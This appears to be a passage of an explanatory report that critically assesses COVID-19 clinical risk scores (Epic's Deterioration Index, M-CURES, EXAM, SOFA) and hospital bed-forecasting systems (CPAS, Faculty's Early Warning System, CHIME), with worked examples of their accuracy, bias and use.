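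In 103 of the stays (26%), the patient went on to need intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The AUROC was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84), a respectable result similar to those of other hospital warning scores before the pandemic.

Two intensive care doctors on the team helped choose a high threshold of 68.8, meant to identify patients who would probably need intensive care. About 54 patients reached it, and 40 of them deteriorated, a positive predictive value of 74%. But the other 63 patients who deteriorated never reached it beforehand, so the sensitivity was only 39%. The median warning time was 24 hours, but a quarter of the patients had 1.4 hours or less and another quarter had more than three days.

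The low threshold, 37.9, was for finding patients who could move to a lower level of care, such as a field hospital. Singh and colleagues applied it to the 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not deteriorated. Of these, 55 later deteriorated. Among patients who had stayed below 37.9, 90% remained well, compared with 81% of all 286, so the gain was modest. The AUROC for this task was 0.65. The paper gives the size of the low-risk group as 14 patients, or 13%, but 14 is 5% of 286. The other published figures imply a group of about 50, of whom five deteriorated.

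The scores did not differ by race or sex, and the index ranked Black and white patients, and men and women, about equally well. Because 43% of the patients were Black, this is a better test than many hospitals could have run, but it is still small. Singh and colleagues say the wide confidence intervals don't rule out bias against Black patients.

Both thresholds may do worse elsewhere, because the team chose them by looking at results for the same patients.

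### What a ward could do with these numbers

A ward could reasonably send a senior nurse or a rapid-response team to every patient whose score reached 68.8. About three in four of them would be getting worse, which is a low rate of false alarms for a hospital alert. But staff could not assume that a patient without an alert was safe, because most of the patients who deteriorated never triggered one.

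A hospital could not send patients to a field hospital based on a low score, because one in ten of them would deteriorate where there was less equipment. A doctor could use a low score to decide whose notes to read first. Most patients fell between the two thresholds, where Singh and colleagues thought the score had limited value.

A bed planner could do even less with it, because the index, read as a percentage, overstated the risk throughout.

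### Tests up to 2026

Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) analyzed much more data in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, with over five million scores for 13,737 patients. The index did acceptably when they judged each score separately but poorly when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. Judging whole stays is closer to what staff experience, because an alert goes off if a patient crosses the threshold even once. The index also did worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, a group too small to assess in most hospitals.

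*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in March 2026, combined seven studies covering 542,983 hospital encounters. The pooled AUROC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own figures for three sites. On average, the index therefore ranked patients about as well as Epic claimed, although results varied between hospitals far more than chance would explain.

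The review also collected results at particular thresholds, including some from two 2024 studies by Edelson's and Shashikumar's teams.

| Study | Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh (COVID-19 patients) | 69 | 39% | 74% |
| Shashikumar | 60 | 30% | 16% |
| Edelson | 54 | 24% | 14% |
| Edelson | 41 | 50% | 6% |

At a threshold of 41, staff would answer about 16 false alarms for each true one and still miss half of the patients who deteriorated. The Michigan figure is much higher partly because a quarter of those patients deteriorated, and partly because Singh and colleagues counted any deterioration later in the stay. When they counted only events within 4 to 24 hours of a score, their positive predictive values fell too. The reviewers advise caution with the Michigan result because it covers only COVID-19 patients. That limitation matters on wards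 today, where most patients have other conditions, but not when the result is applied to COVID-19 patients.

### M-CURES: nine entries from the record

Many of the same Michigan researchers then built a replacement whose workings anyone can inspect, the Michigan Critical Care Utilization and Risk Evaluation System (M-CURES). *Early identification of patients admitted to hospital for covid-19 at risk* (Kamran, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes it. The researchers had few COVID-19 patients to learn from, so they trained it on 35,040 admissions from 2015 to 2019 of people who needed oxygen.

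The model uses nine inputs, selected from 2,686 possible ones. Five are age, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, oxygen flow and the type of oxygen monitoring. Two are blood tests, for acidity and carbon dioxide. The last two are the angle of the head of the bed and whether the patient was standing, sitting or lying when a nurse took their blood pressure. A patient who can stand for the reading is probably fairly well. The model therefore relies partly on what nurses have already noticed, which may improve its predictions but also means it gives nurses less new information.

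Every four hours the program turns the nine entries into 88 yes-or-no features, some of which record only whether anyone took a measurement. It runs them through 500 logistic regressions, each fitted to a different random sample of four-hour periods, and averages the results. The average is the predicted risk that, within five days of admission, the patient will die or need a ventilator, drugs to support blood pressure, or heated high-flow oxygen through the nose.

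Kamran and colleagues tested it on 956 COVID-19 admissions in Michigan and 8,335 at 12 other American medical centres. The team sent out its code, and each hospital ran it on its own patients and returned summary results without sharing patient records. The AUROC was 0.80 in Michigan and between 0.77 and 0.84 elsewhere. Predicted and observed risks differed by an average of four percentage points or less in every group. Performance was similar across sexes, ages and races. The AUROC at two sites fell below 0.6 in the summer of 2020, when they had few cases.

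On the same Michigan patients, Epic's index had an AUROC of 0.66, far below the 0.79 in the earlier study, probably in part because everyone in the new study was already on oxygen, which made the patients more alike. Also, 83% of the Michigan outcomes were the start of high-flow oxygen, which M-CURES was trained to predict and Epic's index was not. The comparison shows that a model can do better at the task it was built for, but not that M-CURES would beat Epic's index on a general ward.

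The most interesting result for planning concerns early discharge. The team looked for patients whose average risk over the first 48 hours was so low that at most 5% of them would deteriorate. At the best site, the model identified 41.6% of the low-risk patients, and each could have freed 5.2 bed-days by leaving at 48 hours, or about 216 bed-days for every 100 low-risk patients. At another site, each could have freed 7.8 bed-days, but the model identified fewer of them. These are upper limits, because patients also stay in hospital for reasons the model doesn't include, such as having nobody at home to look after them.

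### EXAM: training at 20 sites without moving records

Researchers trained M-CURES on data from one hospital, then sent the finished model to the others. A project coordinated by the chip maker Nvidia instead let hospitals in several countries train one model together. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes this model, EXAM, which predicts how much oxygen support an emergency patient will need 24 and 72 hours later. It uses the patient's first chest X-ray and about 20 entries from their record, such as age, vital signs and blood tests.

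The team coded each patient's outcome as 0 for breathing room air, 0.25 for low-flow oxygen, 0.5 for high-flow oxygen or a mask ventilator, 0.75 for mechanical ventilation and 1 for death. A neural network for images reduces the X-ray to 512 numbers, and a second network combines these with the patient's record to produce a score between 0 and 1.

Privacy law makes it slow and difficult to pool X-rays and records from several countries. Federated learning avoids this by moving the model instead of the data. A central server sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it for one pass through its own patients and sends back only the changed weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. The server averages them, giving more say to hospitals with more data:

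$$w^{\text{new}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the value hospital $k$ returned for a given weight, $n_k$ is the amount of training data there, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ hospitals. If a hospital with 3,000 cases returns 0.2 for some weight and one with 1,000 cases returns 0.6, the new value is 0.3. The server sends the averaged model out again, and the cycle repeats 200 times.

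The 20 sites had 16,148 cases between them. The table gives the average AUROC for predictions 24 hours ahead.

| Training | Tested on the site's own patients | Tested on patients from all sites |
|---|---|---|
| At one site | 0.795 | 0.667 |
| Federated | 0.920 | 0.920 |

The gain is large, but the single-site models were weak baselines, since a neural network for X-rays needs far more cases than a small hospital has. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) repeated the comparison with 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the AUROC by about 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. The clear gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, so a large hospital with a simple model has little reason to join.

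EXAM's 0.92 also can't be compared with the Epic index's 0.79. EXAM's patients included many who turned out not to have COVID-19, up to 95% at some sites, and it is easier to tell breathless patients from healthy ones in an emergency department than to rank patients already admitted.

At Cooley Dickinson Hospital in Massachusetts, which had no part in the training, EXAM identified 95% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours, with a specificity of 88%. If 20 of 1,000 emergency patients had one of these outcomes, it would flag 19 of them along with about 116 others. This test and two smaller ones were at hospitals under the same ethics board as Mass General Brigham, the group that had developed EXAM's forerunner and supplied five of the training sites. The tests therefore show more about how EXAM performs on new patients than about how it would perform in an unrelated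 health system.

Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the model predicts the oxygen doctors gave, which early in the pandemic was sometimes more than the patient needed. Federated training also doesn't guarantee privacy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from the updates hospitals send. The team found that the model did about as well when hospitals shared only the largest 25% of their updates, which gives an attacker less information. When the paper came out, no regulator had approved EXAM, and its developers said it was for research only.

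### Do patients do better?

A good AUROC doesn't show that anyone benefits, because staff may already know that the patient is getting worse, or may have no better treatment to offer. Kamran and colleagues say that nobody will know how M-CURES affects patients or bed use until a hospital uses it.

*The Epic Deterioration Index*, a commentary from the American Council on Science and Health, discusses a study of a hospital alert triggered at a score of 65. Deaths fell by 0.4%, which was neither statistically nor clinically significant. The commentary suggests that the alert may have saved money by shortening stays or avoiding intensive care. The alert also missed many patients who scored below 65 but needed more care, as expected from the Michigan figures. The study doesn't support the claim of saved lives in Epic's press release, though it doesn't prove that the alert was useless.

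Studies of the Epic Deterioration Index that lack a control group can't distinguish successful interventions from false alarms. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, the record shows a high score followed by no deterioration, as it would after a false alarm. To tell the two apart, a hospital would have to show the scores on randomly chosen wards and hide them on the others.

### Moving a patient and refusing one a ventilator

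The uses so far concern where a patient should be and how closely staff should watch them. If staff rely on a score and move the wrong patient to a quieter ward, the staff there can send the patient back, at some risk. Mistakes in rationing are harder to undo, because when two patients need the only available ventilator, the one who doesn't get it will probably die.

American states and hospitals prepared for that with crisis standards of care, which are plans for emergencies in which normal care is impossible. These plans are generally meant to save the most lives and to do so fairly, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. To save the most lives, most plans rank patients by their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. In a 2020 survey of 26 hospital triage policies, 20 used SOFA.

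European intensive care specialists devised SOFA in 1994 to describe how ill patients with sepsis were. It involves no machine learning. It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: the lungs, brain, circulation, kidneys, liver and blood clotting. The total runs from 0 (no organ dysfunction) to 24. A patient with a lower total gets a higher priority.

Robert Raschke of the University of Arizona and colleagues tested how well the SOFA score predicted death in the patients the triage plans were written for. Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports their results for 675 people at 18 intensive care units in the American Southwest, scored just before they went on a ventilator. Nearly 60% died or went to hospice care. SOFA's AUROC was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance and significantly worse than the 0.66 for age alone.

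SOFA's design explains much of its poor performance in predicting COVID-19 deaths. COVID-19 patients who need a ventilator have failing lungs, but most have little else wrong that SOFA measures. In Raschke's study, 84% had 3 or 4 points for the lungs, while 95% had 0 or 1 for circulation and 94% had 0 or 1 for clotting. The total scores therefore bunched together, with half between 4 and 8. ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* adds that only three of the six organ scores are associated with death from COVID-19. Raschke's team had to exclude another 297 patients whose records lacked the data for a SOFA score, and missing data would also be a problem in a real emergency. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality in patients with COVID-19*, a later study, also found that age was the better predictor.

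### The same score, a different risk

A score can also be unfair to some groups of patients. Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, examined 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients. In a simulation of a widely used crisis plan, these errors wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients, about 2,600 people, out of the top priority group.

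LAPS2, which relies on laboratory results, was more accurate than SOFA (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.68) and better calibrated overall, but it erred in the same direction. Leaving out creatinine, the blood measure behind SOFA's kidney points, reduced the gap. A likely reason is that long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, raises creatinine and so adds points even when the kidneys aren't newly failing.

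Other data are consistent with this. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* found that Black patients in critical care died less often than white patients with the same SOFA score. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, from February 2026, cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two other severity scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

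The Michigan study found that Epic's scores did not differ by race, but that does not show the index is fair. With a fair index, patients with the same score face the same risk regardless of race, even if average scores differ between racial groups. Testing this within each group would take many more hospital stays than the study's 392.

### Why have a common rule at all?

Despite these faults, serious arguments support a written rule. Without one, the decision falls to whichever doctor is on duty, whose accuracy and prejudices nobody has measured. Because anyone can apply SOFA to old records, Ashana and colleagues could detect its bias and test a correction. A rule also spares doctors from having to choose between their own patients and makes it harder for a well-connected family to jump the queue.

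One objection to a common rule is that any error in it is repeated in every hospital that adopts it, while the errors of individual doctors may partly cancel out. The evidence supports having a common rule more strongly than it supports using SOFA as that rule. SOFA's AUROC is 0.59, so a difference of one or two points is not a good reason to give a ventilator to one patient over another, and a lottery among patients with similar scores would cause few extra deaths. Age would rank patients better, but a plan that used age alone would openly put older people last.

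### Did any hospital ration beds by a machine-learning score?

Reported uses of the index stop short of rationing care. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in spring 2021, before the Delta wave, that no hospital had yet had to activate its crisis standards. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* covers 22 Midwestern hospitals from March 2020 to March 2022, and none of them activated crisis standards or ran out of ventilators in that time.

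Hospitals did use models to allocate other scarce resources. According to Reuter, after thousands of positive tests overwhelmed the Cleveland Clinic's programme of daily phone calls from nurses, the clinic chose which infected people to call based on their predicted risk of needing hospital care. Other hospitals used risk scores to decide whom to contact first about antibody treatment.

Michigan came closest to using Epic's index to allocate beds. In March 2020 its leaders expected three times as many patients as their 1,000 beds could hold, even in the best case. They prepared a field hospital in an indoor running track and considered using the index to choose which patients to send there. Karandeep Singh, who led the evaluation, told Reuter that being right about 90% of low scorers was not enough to base a decision on, but that the hospital would have thought about using the score if patients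 had far exceeded its capacity, which never happened.

When intensive care is nearly full, using the index to move patients is harder to distinguish from using it to ration care. Parkview's doctors used the index to help decide which patients to transfer to hospitals with free intensive care beds, and giving one patient the last such bed denies it to another. Most of the hospitals in Reuter's survey did not tell patients whether a model had played a part in their care, so a score could have influenced these decisions without the patients knowing.

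## The NHS capacity planning system: from patient risk to beds needed

A severity score can help a doctor decide which patient to move, but a hospital also needs to know how many beds it will fill next week, including those for people who haven't arrived yet. Two groups built systems to estimate this for English hospitals. Mihaela van der Schaar's team at the University of Cambridge worked with NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, on the COVID-19 Capacity Planning and Analysis System (CPAS). The company Faculty built the COVID-19 Early Warning System with NHS England.

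### From admissions to occupied beds

Suppose a hospital admits 40 COVID-19 patients a day, 20% of them need intensive care, and each of those patients stays in intensive care for 10 days. Eight patients enter the unit every day. Once the numbers are steady, the unit holds everyone who arrived in the last 10 days, or 80 patients.

If admissions double overnight to 80 a day, 16 patients enter the unit each day but only eight leave, because those leaving arrived before the rise. Occupancy grows by eight a day, to 88 after one day, 120 after five and 160 after 10. If admissions then fall back to 40, the unit takes another 10 days to return to 80 patients. Managers who watch only the occupied beds therefore notice a surge late, and they may close beds too early if they watch only admissions.

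The delay is longer when measured from positive tests. *Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning* found that the number of patients on COVID-19 wards at Vancouver General Hospital correlated strongly (about 0.9) with the number of cases reported 18 days earlier.

The general rule is

$$B(t)=\sum_{s\ge 0}A(t-s)\,q(s)$$

Here $B(t)$ is the number of intensive care beds in use on day $t$, $A(t-s)$ is the number of patients admitted to hospital $s$ days earlier, and $q(s)$ is the chance that such a patient is in intensive care on day $t$. In the example, $q$ is 0.2 for 10 days and then zero. Those chances add up to 2, so 40 admissions a day fill 2 × 40 = 80 beds. $A$ comes from a forecast of the epidemic, and $q$ comes from a model of patients' risks and lengths of stay.

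An error in the expected length of stay causes a proportional error in the number of beds needed. If stays average 12 days instead of 10, the hospital needs 96 beds rather than the planned 80, leaving it 16 short. If admissions are also 20% higher than forecast, it needs 115 beds, 44% more than planned. The number of beds depends on the average stay rather than the typical one, because a few patients who stay for two months can fill many beds.

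In *Forecasting critical care bed requirements for COVID-19 patients in England*, infectious disease modellers at CMMID in London ran their projections with median stays of eight and 10 days, and assumed that hospitals had reported 100%, 90% or 80% of their admissions. If the two sets of stays differ only in scale, the most pessimistic combination requires 56% more beds than the most optimistic one, without counting uncertainty about the epidemic itself. Patients also move between wards and intensive care. *Importance of patient bed pathways and length of stay differences* (Leclerc, Fuller and colleagues, 2021) examines how those moves affect forecasts of bed occupancy in England.

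### The risk of each patient

In *CPAS*, Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020) describe a system that estimates $A$ and $q$ separately and then combines them. To estimate the patient risks, they linked three sets of English records: a national surveillance scheme that followed COVID-19 patients in 94 NHS trusts (organisations that each run one or more hospitals), a database of measurements from the first 24 hours of intensive care, and past hospital diagnoses. By 20 May 2020 they had data on 18,101 hospital patients and 10,868 intensive care patients. The system retrained its models every day.

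CPAS predicts four events: admission to intensive care, ventilation, death and discharge. For each event it has a separate model for each of the next 30 days. The model for day $\tau$ estimates the hazard $h(\tau)$, the chance that the event happens on that day if it hasn't happened before. The chance that a patient enters intensive care on exactly day $\tau$ is then

$$p(\tau)=h(\tau)\prod_{s<\tau}\big(1-h(s)\big)$$

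If a patient's hazard of entering intensive care is 5% on the first day, 4% on the second and 3% on the third, the chance of staying out for all three days is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97, or 88.5%. The chance of entering intensive care within those three days is therefore 11.5%. For 40 such patients, the hospital should expect between four and five admissions to intensive care.

This part of CPAS is machine learning in the full sense. A program called AutoPrognosis chose the models by searching 192 combinations of methods for filling in missing values, selecting inputs, making the prediction and calibrating it. For the prediction, it most often picked XGBoost, the boosted-tree program behind the Wuhan rule.

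Qian and colleagues tested the seven-day risks on the 1,200 patients available by 30 March 2020. They split the patients into ten parts and made predictions for each part with models trained on the other nine. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Intensive care | Death | Ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPAS, all inputs | 0.835 | 0.871 | 0.771 |
| CPAS, demographic inputs only | 0.770 | 0.799 | 0.702 |
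| Cox model, all inputs | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.690 |
| Charlson index | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.530 |

The Cox model is the standard statistical method for modelling the time until an event, and the Charlson index scores a patient's long-term illnesses. CPAS outperformed both by a wide margin, much wider than XGBoost's margin over the 4C Mortality Score. But the test included no patients from a later period, and 1,200 patients is a small sample for searching through 192 combinations.

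Measuring how well the system ranks patients by risk is also the wrong test for planning beds, because calibration matters more. CPAS has a calibration step, but the paper doesn't report how well calibrated the risks were.

### The forecast of admissions

To forecast admissions, CPAS starts with Google's mobility data. It converts mobility into a contact rate using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a flexible curve and gives an uncertainty range around it. All hospitals share this curve. CPAS then uses the contact rate in a compartmental model with an added group for hospital patients.

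A second Gaussian process, separate for each hospital, corrects the epidemic curve using that hospital's own admissions. In simplified form,

$$\beta_h(t)=f\big(M_h(t)\big), \qquad A_h(t)=H_h(t)+\varepsilon_h(t)$$

where $M_h$ is the mobility around hospital $h$, $\beta_h$ the contact rate, $H_h$ the number of hospital patients from the compartmental model and $\varepsilon_h$ the correction. If the epidemic curve gave 50 admissions a day last week but only 40 people came, the correction pulls tomorrow's forecast down towards 40. Further ahead it fades, and the forecast returns to the epidemic curve. (In the published equations nobody ever leaves the hospital group, so $H_h$ counts everyone admitted so far, while $A_h$ is a daily number. The program presumably used the daily increase.)

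The forecast also requires values for future mobility. By default, CPAS assumes that mobility will stay at its average for the last seven days, but a planner can enter other values to create a scenario, for example to see what effect reopening shops might have.

A simulator combines the forecast with the predictions of patient risk. For each future day, it creates as many imaginary patients as the forecast predicts and gives them the characteristics of the area's past patients. It then uses their risks to draw at random whether and when each one enters intensive care. Repeating this many times gives a range for the number of beds needed. The method works as long as new patients resemble recent ones, which stops being true when a new variant spreads or when older people get vaccinated first.

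CPAS adds up the hospitals' forecasts to get regional and national ones. Errors in individual hospitals' forecasts partly cancel out, but an error in the shared mobility curve doesn't, because it shifts many of the forecasts in the same direction.

### The test against actual admissions

Qian and colleagues compared seven-day forecasts of hospital admissions with the actual numbers on three dates. The table shows the average error in national admissions per day.

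| Forecast date, 2020 | CPAS | Gaussian process alone | Compartmental model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March, before the peak | 14.35 | 43.51 | 63.25 |
| 30 March, at the peak | 46.47 | 120.59 | 324.59 |
| 23 April, after the peak | 25.19 | 39.35 | 123.57 |

Combining the two methods clearly helped nationally, but the advantage was less consistent at the five hospitals with the most patients, where CPAS had the lowest error in 10 of 15 comparisons. Its errors at these hospitals ranged from 1.4 to 11.5 admissions a day. If a hospital received 11.5 more patients than forecast every day for a week, it would have about 80 unexpected patients. About 16 of them would need intensive care at the 20% rate used in the earlier example.

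The test was easy in several ways. CPAS was compared only with its own components, not with a forecast of no change, which beat many models in the US Forecast Hub. The test covered one week, although CPAS forecasts 30 days. All three dates fell in the first months of the pandemic, when mobility was most informative. The March forecasts were also retrospective, since the first trial started at four hospitals in the week of 20 April (NHS Digital, *Trials begin of machine learning system to help hospitals*, 2020).

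The paper includes no test of bed occupancy. The simulation it describes counts patients entering intensive care but omits how they leave, so it does not account for length of stay.

The nearest thing to a test of CPAS's projections is an "illustrative use case" from a central London hospital. On 23 March, CPAS projected that the hospital would need intensive care capacity for 35 more patients by mid-April, with a range of 20 to 50, and 42 patients entered intensive care. That is a good result for one hospital, but it compares the capacity needed with the number of arrivals, and some of the 42 may have left before the last ones came.

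In the paper's account, the managers used this estimate to decide to convert general wards rather than plan on transferring patients to the Nightingale, London's emergency field hospital. The case illustrates how a hospital could use CPAS, but it isn't evidence that one did, because the managers can't have used CPAS on 23 March. According to the University of Cambridge, van der Schaar's group called for this kind of tool only in late March and received its first patient data after that. The projection also assumed that mobility would stay at its lockdown level, but the prime minister didn't announce the lockdown until the evening of 23 March.

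It is also unclear how widely hospitals used CPAS later. Qian and colleagues write that they deployed it to hospitals across the UK, but their source is NHS Digital's announcement of the four-hospital trial. NHS Digital planned a wider rollout only if that trial succeeded.

### The Early Warning System

Faculty's system has a better documented history of use, but its accuracy is less well documented. It forecast admissions and the beds they would need up to three weeks ahead, for 137 trusts, their regions and the country. techUK's *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study that Faculty wrote, lists positive tests, calls to the 111 health line and mobility data among the inputs.

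The forecasts came from a Bayesian hierarchical model, a statistical method, although Faculty calls the system AI. The model, like IHME's first, forecasts each place using data from the others as well as its own. If admissions rise at three trusts in a region and stay flat at a fourth, the forecast for the fourth rises a little too.

techUK gives about 1,000 users across the NHS, from the national incident team to analysts at single trusts. Marc Warner (2023), Faculty's chief executive, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that incident directors used the forecasts every day, as one of many sources, to decide when to move people between hospitals and where to send ventilators. Some of the forecasts also went to SPI-M, the modelling group that advised the government.

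Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* reports that the system was "112% better" at predicting admissions than a simpler model, and gives no other accuracy figure. No error can fall by more than 100%, so this may mean that the simpler model's error was 2.12 times as large, a reduction of 53%. Faculty doesn't say which simpler model it used, which dates it compared or how it measured accuracy. The number of forecasts is also uncertain. Warner refers to "millions of accurate individual predictions" and Faculty to over half a million, though they may be counting different things.

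The NHS could judge the forecasts' accuracy because the dashboard displayed past forecasts beside the actual numbers and showed how reliable the intervals had been. That is good practice, and better than most hospitals got from Epic. But outsiders can't check the claim of accuracy without those records. The system also won a Health Service Journal award for healthcare analytics in March 2022. Faculty (2022) describes the award as recognition of its partnership with the NHS, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts were.

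### Would a calculator have done as well?

Many hospitals used a far simpler tool. The University of Pennsylvania's COVID-19 Hospital Impact Model for Epidemics (CHIME) is a free online calculator with no machine learning. It runs an SIR model, which is SEIR without the exposed group. *Challenge of forecasting demand of medical resources and supplies during a pandemic*, which compared three such calculators for Lebanon, explains that users enter figures for the hospital, the spread of the virus and the severity of the disease. CHIME then projects admissions, beds, intensive care beds and ventilators.

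The weakness of such a calculator is that its results depend heavily on the user's inputs. Suppose infections double every four days and people stay infectious for 14 days on average. As long as few people are immune, infections grow 38-fold in three weeks. If distancing cuts contacts by 30%, the doubling time rises to about seven days and infections grow only eightfold in the same period. A hospital manager in March 2020 had no good way to know whether distancing was cutting contacts by 30% or 50%.

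One hospital group on the US Gulf Coast modified CHIME to plot a separate line for each of several reproduction numbers, like the possible paths on a hurricane map, and added actual bed use as the data came in. According to *Locally Informed Modeling to Predict Hospital and Intensive Care Unit Capacity*, local leaders already knew how to read such charts. They could see which line the hospital was following without relying on a single forecast.

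Nobody seems to have tested CPAS against CHIME on the same hospitals. The closest comparison is between CPAS and its own compartmental model, whose national errors were four to seven times as large. This suggests a calculator should at least be corrected with the latest admissions, which a careful user can do by hand. The comparison doesn't show that the patient-level machine learning improved the bed count, because Qian and colleagues never tested it against assuming that a fixed share of patients need intensive care.

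That share may be enough in a large hospital, where individual differences average out. If half the patients have a 10% risk and half a 30% risk, the planner can use 20% for everyone. Individual risks help when the mix of patients changes. If three-quarters of next week's patients have the higher risk, the average rises to 25%, and an estimate based on 20% will be a fifth too low.

The best published test of bed forecasts in England concerns an even simpler method. *Evaluation of a pragmatic approach to predicting COVID-19-positive hospital bed occupancy* (Lovett, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) used a linear regression to predict occupied general and acute beds in North West London from recent cases. The method first reduced the case numbers to allow for vaccination, counting each vaccinated case as a tenth of an unvaccinated one. If 60% of an age group is vaccinated, 1,000 cases count as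 460. The regression then used the reduced case numbers from between three and 10 days earlier, depending on which delay had recently worked best.

They made the forecasts live, twice a week, for the region's Gold Command, the group of senior health leaders who ran the response. The table shows the version that handled age groups separately.

| Period | Average error in beds | Outcomes inside the 95% intervals |
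|---|---|---|
| 12 July to 18 October 2021 | 10.8% | 98% |
| 19 October to 15 December 2021 | 20.0% | 42% |
| 16 December 2021 to 21 January 2022 | 110.4% | 8% |

An error of about 11% up to 10 days ahead is good enough to plan with. But the 98% figure makes the early intervals look better than they were. On 21 July, the forecast for a week later was 171 beds, with an interval from 0 to 419. Lovett and colleagues also set the boundaries between the periods afterwards, at the dates when the errors changed, so the first period looks more orderly than it would have at the time.

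The model failed in December, when Omicron arrived and a much smaller share of infections led to a hospital stay. An average error above 100% almost certainly means the model predicted far too many beds. The same change could have made CPAS and the Early Warning System less accurate, since both learned from past patients or cases, but no published figures show how either performed that winter.

### Did the forecasts change decisions?

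Most of the evidence comes from the system's builders and their clients. In techUK, Faculty states that the Early Warning System helped supply managers send ventilators and oxygen where hospitals needed them, and gave leaders confidence to restart routine operations. Keith Willett, who directed NHS England's response, adds that his team could discuss likely problems with local leaders one to two weeks in advance. These are credible accounts from people who used the system, but they include no example of a transfer, rota or cancelled operation that would have been different without it.

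Warner told the inquiry that he had seen the effects of Faculty's NHS work first hand, though he returned to Faculty full time in mid-July 2020, before the second wave. Lovett and colleagues report that Gold Command used their forecasts in planning, but they don't measure what it did with them. Overton (2022) reports that EpiBeds, a model of patients' routes through hospital, gave the NHS weekly forecasts of occupied beds for all four UK nations, but also doesn't measure what the NHS did with them. IHME's claim that its forecasts led the University of Washington's hospitals to add beds also comes from the team that made the forecasts.

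The clearest account of a bed forecast influencing a decision involves no machine learning. Around 7 March 2020, Warner compared a prediction of at least 200,000 hospital patients with the NHS's 100,000 beds and wrote that the service would be "completely overwhelmed" at the peak. A week later, he watched two advisers show Prime Minister Boris Johnson how close the country was to running out of capacity. He recalls that Johnson left the meeting expecting to need lockdown measures much sooner. This is one participant's memory, and Johnson was also receiving other advice.

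The comparison doesn't convert admissions into occupied beds. If 200,000 patients arrived evenly over 100 days and each stayed 10 days, they would occupy 20,000 beds at a time. Warner's statement doesn't make clear whether the 200,000 were a total or a peak. His conclusion may still have been right, because admissions in an epidemic are never even and other patients already occupied most of the beds.

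We can't tell from what happened in hospitals whether the forecasts helped. The University of Exeter's *The flagship Nightingale hospitals were under-utilised* reports that occupancy of English beds suitable for ventilation never exceeded 62% nationally between 27 March and 5 June 2020. Lockdown, extra beds and postponed surgery all contributed to this spare capacity, and nobody can tell how much of it came from better forecasts. To find out, the NHS would have had to give the forecasts to some trusts first and compare their transfers and cancellations with those of the other trusts.

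### Bed forecasting in 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence that hospitals were still running dedicated COVID-19 bed forecasts in 2025 and 2026. Lovett and colleagues recommend their regression for future pandemics when a health service can't build a more sophisticated model, provided that someone continually monitors its errors. In October 2026, the CDC was still forecasting US admissions, but hospitals had to work out for themselves how many beds those admissions would require.

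Few would bother to convert forecast admissions into beds, and the reason may be that the numbers are now so small. The CDC's median forecast for the week ending 24 October was 3,600 admissions nationwide. A hospital that receives one in a thousand of these would admit about four patients that week. If 20% of them still needed 10 days of intensive care, which is probably too high a share now, they would occupy about one intensive care bed.
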